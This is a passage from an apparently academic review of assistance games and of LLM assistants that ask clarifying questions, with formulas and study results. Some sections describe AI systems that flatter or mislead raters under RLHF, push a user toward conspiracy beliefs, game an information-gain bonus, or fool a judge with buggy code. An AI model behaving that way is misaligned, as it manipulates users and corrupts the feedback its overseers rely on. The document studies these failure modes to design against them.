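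Judging everything by Bob's later preferences is even worse, because it ignores his initial objection and rewards even a single step of influence. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this, since people rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a high rating by flattering or misleading them.

Relying on earlier preferences can trap people, even though it seems to remove the incentive to change what they want. If Bob starts as a believer and later loses interest, the system will try to convert him back. It can even push someone away from their starting preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he scores every step at −10.

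Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives:

| What the assistant maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward by the preferences the person would have had without it | It still makes Derek a poet, and it can't aim for any improvement on how he would have developed anyway |
| Reward by current preferences, with all influence on them forbidden | In most of the examples, it may do nothing at all |
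| Reward by current preferences, one step ahead | It still offers clickbait, which pleases at once and disappoints later |
| Reward by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the set, and the assistant may still lead the person away from it |
| A policy that none of the person's possible selves rates below inaction | With Bob, only inaction qualifies |

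The last objective, their own proposal, does permit influence that every version of the person would welcome. It becomes useless when the versions disagree strongly. It also requires a clear definition of "doing nothing", which may be hard to give for a system people already use every day.

Some influence can be good, which makes forbidding all of it harder to defend. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons, which he dislikes at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but many people would approve of this influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective, and that designers will have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

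### Help that changes a person's skill

Teaching is a kind of influence that people usually ask for, but a helper that maximises immediate results has little reason to teach. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. The coach can't observe the learner's skill directly, and its help affects how that skill develops. The learner becomes dependent if the coach helps too much, and crashes without learning anything if it helps too little.

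The coach mixes the learner's commands with those of an expert program:

executed action = λ × expert's action + (1 − λ) × learner's action

It chooses λ, between 0 and 1, from the drone's position and an estimate of the learner's skill. It updates this estimate by Bayes' rule, using the time the learner takes to pass each gate.

Wang and colleagues point out that this isn't an assistance game, because the two players have different rewards. The learner wants a good lap now and is willing to rely on the coach. The coach's reward is how well the learner would do if the coach left. Calculating that takes a lot of computation, so in training the coach gets a reward each time a simulated learner's skill rises. These learners follow a Boltzmann model in which β grows with skill. Beginners improve mostly through successes, while better pilots also learn from failures.

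In the study, 33 people each trained for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches. They flew test laps before and after:

| Coach | Fall in average lap time | Fall in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned coach | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Help that fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Smallest correction needed for safety and success | 6.2% | 1.1 |

Only the group with the learned coach improved significantly on both measures. The differences between groups were not significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16), so the evidence that this coach is better than the others is suggestive at most. No group practised without an AI coach, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

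A designer who makes independent competence the objective ranks one standard above the rest, which is the kind of choice Carroll and colleagues describe. The choice is easy to accept here, since people who sign up for coaching presumably want to fly better. But a person who only wants the parcel delivered might prefer the copilot.

### Repeated games with changing preferences

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (July 2026) ask what an assistant can guarantee if θ may differ in every round. Each of the T rounds is a one-step assistance game in which the person acts on their current preference θ_t, the assistant replies, and the reward is between 0 and 1. The assistant observes the reward for its reply, but not the reward another reply would have received.

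Because the person can signal afresh in every round, the assistant doesn't need to track θ from one round to the next. What the pair has to learn is a code, meaning which action the person takes for each preference and how the assistant answers each action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

R = α max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r_t

The maximum is over all fixed codes (π_H, π_A), chosen with hindsight, and r_t is the reward the players earned in round t. The factor α is the fraction of the best code's reward that the players have to match. Suppose the best code would have earned 800 points in 1,000 rounds and the players earned 480. With α = 1, the regret is 320. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, the target is 506 and the regret is 26.

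For α = 1 − 1/e, the regret of their learning methods grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. In these methods, the person works out a good code from past preferences and revises it about √T times. The assistant learns how to answer by trial and error and has to adapt after each revision. Its total loss from following p successive codes grows like √(Tp), which is T^(3/4) when p = √T.

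If the players agree before the game on how to spell out a new code through a sequence of actions, the person can announce each revision. The assistant then skips most of the trial and error, and regret grows like T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(1/2) is 100, although both bounds also include factors that grow with the number of actions. No method can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors.

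### Why 63 per cent is the limit

Finding the best code is hard even if the players know how often each preference occurs. Suppose a person may want any of 100 dishes but can signal only by ringing one of three bells. The assistant responds by laying out one of many possible sets of ingredients, each suitable for some of the dishes. Each bell can stand for only one set, so the person and the assistant have to find the three sets that together cover the most dishes.

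This is the maximum coverage problem. A simple method is to repeatedly pick the set that adds the most uncovered dishes. With k bells, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is below 1/e, or about 0.37, so the method achieves at least 63 per cent of the optimum. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any higher fraction is NP-hard.

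Ananthakrishnan and colleagues derive their own 63 per cent limit from this result. They assume, as most computer scientists believe, that RP and NP differ, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm. The limit concerns the worst case, so a pair with only a few dishes and bells could still find the best code by trying every one.

### When preferences react to play

These guarantees assume that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. The preferences may change any number of times, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail without this assumption.

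In one example, a person has one of three preferences in each round and can send the assistant one of two signals. They earn a reward of 1 whenever the assistant identifies the right preference. In hindsight, some fixed code always succeeds in at least two-thirds of the rounds, because it can give a signal to each of the two most common preferences. But suppose an opponent chooses each preference after studying the history of play. The person and the assistant choose their parts of the code separately, and there is always some preference that they communicate with a probability of at most one half. If the opponent chooses such a preference every round, they earn on average at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed code would, however long they play.

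This loss is relative to the full reward of the best code. The example doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee, because two-thirds of the rounds times 0.63 is only 0.42. But with five preferences and four signals, the best code succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, which raises the target to about 0.506. An opponent who holds the players to 0.5 then narrowly defeats the weaker guarantee too.

Bob's preferences react to what the system shows him, but unlike such an opponent, he isn't choosing them to make the system fail. A method could therefore work well with people like him even if it has no worst-case guarantee. High reward would still not show that the system had served him well, because assistance regret scores each round by the preference the person has at the time, and by that standard the system did better by converting him.

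## Language-model assistants that ask and plan (2024 to 2026)

A person who asks a language model for help usually leaves part of what they want unsaid. In the terms of the earlier sections, each message is an action, the state is the conversation so far, and θ is the task the person wants done. A clarifying question provides information but takes effort to answer, as in Boutilier's program. The designer of that program fixed the possible questions and answers in advance, which nobody can do for open conversation.

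### Why models guess instead of asking

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually judge one reply at a time. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A reply that guesses is right half the time, so its expected value is 0.5. A rater who sees only a clarifying question might give it 0.2, because it hasn't yet delivered anything. If the person's answer lets the next reply succeed 95 per cent of the time, then asking has an expected value of 0.85 after subtracting 0.1 for the delay. Training on the ratings still favours the guess. A thoughtful rater could credit the question for what it leads to, but would have to imagine the rest of the conversation.

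*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another asks which method to use and how to handle errors. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for task success, since the code was wrong and the question included no code. The question did much better only when the score covered the turns that followed.

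Wu and colleagues also tested models on questions about short passages. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, asked for clarification on only 15 per cent of those.

### Reading words and actions together

One remedy is to keep an explicit belief over goals and use the language model only to judge how well the person's words fit each goal. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS on this principle. They assume that the person has a joint plan π for both players, follows their own part of it with Boltzmann noise, and sometimes puts a few of its steps into words. The belief over goals g and plans is then

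b′(g, π) ∝ P(a_H | s, π) P(u | s, π) b(g, π)

where u is what the person said. To find its probability, CLIPS lists the commands c that could summarise the plan, and the language model estimates how likely each is to come out as those words:

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) P(c | s, π)

Two vague clues can be strong evidence together. Suppose a person is equally likely to want bread or soup. They walk to the stove, which has a probability of 0.6 if they want soup and 0.2 if they want bread. They then say "pass me the big one", which has a probability of 0.3 if they want soup and 0.1 if they want bread. Either clue alone raises the probability that they want soup to 0.75, and both together raise it to 0.9.

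Like the robot arm of Javdani and colleagues, CLIPS doesn't treat its own actions as evidence.

In the main test, a person and a robot had to reach one of four gems behind locked doors. The robot saw some of the person's actions and heard one instruction, such as a request for a red key when there were several. The researchers also asked 100 people to judge the same kind of scene. Over 30 problems, the averages were:

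| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 90% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 83% |

With four gems, guessing at random would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V did little better than chance. But it is an old model and was given only the last frame of each scene. CLIPS also had an advantage because the simulated partner followed a joint plan, as its model assumed. In a separate set of 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63. In one, the person lays three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out that they need three of each.

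When CLIPS was asked to unlock a red door and there were two, it hedged by choosing the door that led to two of the possible gems. But it selects actions with QMDP, so it has no proper way to estimate the value of asking a question. It also has to consider every goal one by one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding clarifying questions through belief-space planning.

### Choosing the most informative question

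Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, start from the question instead. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, a method for choosing experiments by how much they should reveal. The program asks the question x with the highest expected information gain:

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − Σ p(θ) H[p(y | θ, x)]

Here y is the answer and H is entropy. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. In the two-goal kitchen example, seeing what the person reaches for gives a gain of 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51 bits.

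The second term stops the program from asking questions just because their answers are hard to predict. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of guessing a famous man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" has a gain of 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has a gain of 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if the program knew who he was.

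The language model proposes possible values of θ. The program then discards any that would make an earlier answer unlikely, and treats the rest as equally probable. This check matters a great deal. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted what it had already heard, and became too confident too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew. In the game of Twenty Questions with 100 animals, GPT-4o's success rates were:

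| How the program chose questions | Animals identified |
|---|---|
| The model simply wrote the next question | 45% |
| The model picked the candidate it judged most informative | 70% |
| Most even split of the possibilities | 83% |
| Expected information gain | 93% |
| Expected information gain, without discarding contradictory candidates | 25% |

Calculating carefully from a bad belief gave worse results than not calculating at all. Across six models and three categories, the full method beat direct questioning by an average of 37.4 percentage points.

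The gains were smaller when the program asked 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten films. They were clearest when the questioner and the user were played by different kinds of model. This is encouraging because real people also won't answer as the questioner's model predicts.

However, information gain differs from the value of information. Suppose starting the wrong dish in the kitchen earned 9 points instead of losing 10. The reach would still provide 0.51 bits, but acting at once would be worth 9.6 points and waiting only 8.9. BED-LLM does not account for the stakes or penalize asking. This does no harm in a game with a fixed number of questions, but an assistant also has to decide when to stop asking.

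### Searching through possible dialogues

The formula above values one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination, as in Boutilier's ring. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, look up to three questions ahead. A language model proposes several questions and sorts the remaining possibilities into those that fit a yes and those that fit a no. It then proposes further questions for each case, which gives a tree. A question to which a share p of the possibilities answer yes earns

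−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which peaks at 1 bit for an even split. The program reduces the reward further for uneven splits, adds up the rewards along each branch, and asks the question with the best average.

That average undervalues a question that needs one particular follow-up. For its own future turns, the program averages over all the proposed questions instead of counting only the best one. If three follow-ups would lead to totals of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, the program counts 0.47, although it could get 1 by asking the first.

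Even so, when the program had a list of the possible answers, the method raised GPT-4's success rate from 51 to 71 per cent in Twenty Questions with common items, from 72 to 88 per cent in a simplified medical diagnosis task, and from 44 to 67 per cent in technical troubleshooting. GPT-4 also played the person answering the questions. Hu and colleagues found that looking one step ahead was already effective, so much of the gain probably came from scoring questions by how much information they would provide, rather than from searching further ahead. They acknowledge that their yes-or-no sorting is too strict, because a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. One misleading answer can eliminate the right diagnosis, much as a particle filter can lose the true goal.

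Like Boutilier's program, the planner in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has to decide when to stop asking. It uses tree search to find which of 300 films or products a user wants within five turns. Each node is a belief about which item that is. At each step the planner can ask about an attribute, such as a film's genre, or commit to one item. The search uses PUCT, with prior probabilities proportional to exp(EIG), where EIG is expected information gain, instead of a trained policy. A correct choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5, and each turn loses 0.1. The planner looks up simulated replies in a table of attributes, so its 50 simulations need no language-model calls.

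The researchers removed the search and the information signal in turn. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the success rates on film dialogues were:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the proposed actions | 52.0% |
| Most informative action, one step ahead | 76.5% |
| Tree search without the information signal | 81.6% |
| Both | 89.8% |

In the same test, BED-LLM scored 65.3 per cent and Uncertainty of Thoughts scored 59.2 per cent. Search without the signal also beat the one-step rule in the three shopping domains, so planning several turns ahead helped on its own.

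The reward adds 0.2 times the information gain at every turn, which is questionable because the planner can increase its reward by asking a question whose answer would not change what it does. If the gain is measured in nats, a question with two equally likely answers gains 0.69, which adds 0.14 to the reward, more than the penalty for the turn. An assistance game has no such bonus. Here a fixed rule limits the damage by making the planner commit once its belief is concentrated enough.

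Search gets slow when a language model has to write every simulated reply. Chen, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 740 seconds per turn in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space* (2025). Their planner represents a conversation as a point in a space of meanings, and small networks predict how the point will move as each side speaks. With one second of planning, it earned more reward than ordinary tree search did with 70 seconds. But the reward was either the safety of the conversation or the length of the user's replies, and neither depends on a hidden goal. Replies can also be long because the user has to correct the assistant's mistakes.

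### Training on how the conversation turns out

CollabLLM moves the lookahead into training, so the finished assistant needs no search. Wu and colleagues score a message m by the expected result of the whole conversation:

MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, later turns; g)]

To estimate this, the program simulates how the conversation might continue after m, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who knows the goal g. The reward R combines success at the task, a penalty for long messages, and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Simulating two further turns gave a good balance between results and computation.

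The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these scores and compared it with the original model and with a version whose instructions encouraged it to ask questions:

| Task | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

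The last column shows results for the version trained with online preference optimisation. The work itself improved modestly. The judge's rating for engagement on the document task doubled from 46 to 92, but a similar rating was part of the training reward.

The trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions mentioned earlier, compared with 16 per cent for the original. It also asked about 28 per cent of the clear questions, up from 10 per cent, so it had learned something about when to ask, but also to ask more often whatever the question.

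The evidence from real users is stronger. In a study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those using the trained model spent 10.4 per cent less time than those using the original and 15.6 per cent less than those using the version told to ask questions. The instruction alone therefore made people slower, and one of them complained that the assistant kept asking the same questions. The trained model drew a milder form of this complaint because it sometimes asked for information the person had already given.

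### A proposal to train language models in assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper by outlining how to train a language model in a full assistance game. The designer would collect a large set of task descriptions in ordinary language to serve as θ. A language model would play a person with one of these tasks, and the assistant would see only that person's messages. At the end, another language model would read the hidden description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could instead be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user as well.

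The separate judge is meant to remove a reason to deceive the user. Suppose the assistant writes a program that looks finished but contains a bug, and the user rates it highly. Training on that rating would reward the assistant anyway. A hidden test would catch the bug, so the assistant has a reason to look for it even if the user never would.

This depends heavily on the judge, because an assistant that can fool the simulated user may also fool a similar model that judges the same conversation. Persuasion is less likely to work on hidden tests, but they cover only what their author thought of. As in the Minecraft game, errors in the collection of tasks or in the simulated user would also carry over into the assistant.

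CollabLLM already has most of these parts, although it also rewards engagement. Others have since trained assistants in similar ways. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) treats the user's intent as only partly visible and trains an assistant with reinforcement learning on simulated chats of up to five exchanges. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also uses simulated interaction but puts more weight on how the assistant affects real users. It criticises a related project, UserRL, for testing with only five people. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have given a language model AssistanceZero's combination of goal prediction and search.

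The simulated user may be the weakest part of these evaluations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that language models built as assistants are poor at playing users, even when instructed to. It also found that assistants performed worse with a more realistic simulator, which was trained on the user's side of real conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* points out that real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The success rates in this section that come from simulated users are therefore probably too high.

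### Do models update and ask as they should?

In 2025, Qiu and colleagues introduced a task for checking whether a language model's beliefs follow Bayes' rule. In each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's tastes stay fixed, so a program can calculate the exact belief after every round to compare with the model's. Qiu and colleagues also trained language models to imitate that program's predictions.

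*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines three of the resulting models on the flight they recommend, the probabilities they assign to all three flights, and their beliefs about the user's tastes. A model can be right on one of these and wrong on another. If the cheapest flight is also the shortest, a model that wrongly infers that the user cares about price will recommend the same flight as one that correctly infers that they care about time. The paper's title suggests that the remaining errors come more from the models' beliefs than from how the models use them.

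It is harder to teach a language model to choose questions than to update its beliefs. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to copy a Bayesian agent that also chooses its questions. The skill did not carry over to a task left out of the training, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported that their models' skill at prediction did transfer to new kinds of shopping. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* by rewarding a model's reasoning for the information its questions gained. Training on Twenty Questions improved the model's performance in Medi-Q, a test based on conversations with patients. The methods differ in several ways, so it is not yet clear what makes the skill transfer.

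Such training also saves computation. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains the BED-LLM procedure into models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. With the paper's settings of 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions, the original procedure has to estimate 225 sets of answer probabilities before it asks anything.

None of this settles when a model should ask. A common rule is to ask whenever confidence falls below a threshold, and *Value of Information* (2026) tests this rule among other methods on flight recommendation. The right threshold depends on the stakes. In the kitchen example, where asking lost 2 points but got a reliable answer and the wrong dish lost 10, the threshold was 0.9. It falls to 0.82 if the wrong dish loses only 1 point and rises to 0.98 if the wrong dish loses 100. An assistant that uses a single threshold will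 therefore ask too often when little is at stake or guess when a mistake would be serious.

### Helping without inferring the goal

A rival approach is to give the person more options without working out what they want. Researchers call a person's influence over the future their empowerment. If someone is in a corridor where every door is locked, they will still be there a minute later whatever they do. An assistant that unlocks the doors gives them influence over where they end up, and it doesn't need to know which room they are heading for.

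*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turns this into a reward that an assistant can learn from:

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g)

Here g is a possible future situation, not necessarily one the person wants. Neural networks learn φ, φ′ and ψ from recorded play, so that the products estimate how strongly the present situation predicts g. Only the first term takes the person's action into account, so the difference is large when that action had a large effect on what followed. The assistant learns by ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward, and in some experiments the people, again simulated, keep learning alongside it.

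*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants, whose suggestions often start well but then implement the wrong functions. Maximising the programmer's influence favours writing the predictable code and stopping where the programmer has a real choice to make. The researchers trained assistants this way without human feedback and found them effective at helping with code, but they describe the method as a proof of concept.

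This approach needs no prior over goals, so it can't give the true goal a probability of zero. It still relies on data about how people behave, and it can give people options they have no use for. While the goal is unclear, it often recommends the same help as an assistant with a belief spread over many goals, such as clearing the counter. The two differ once the person says they want bread. An assistant that only counted options would keep the counter clear, because starting the dough uses up the flour and the evening and leaves the person with fewer possible dinners.
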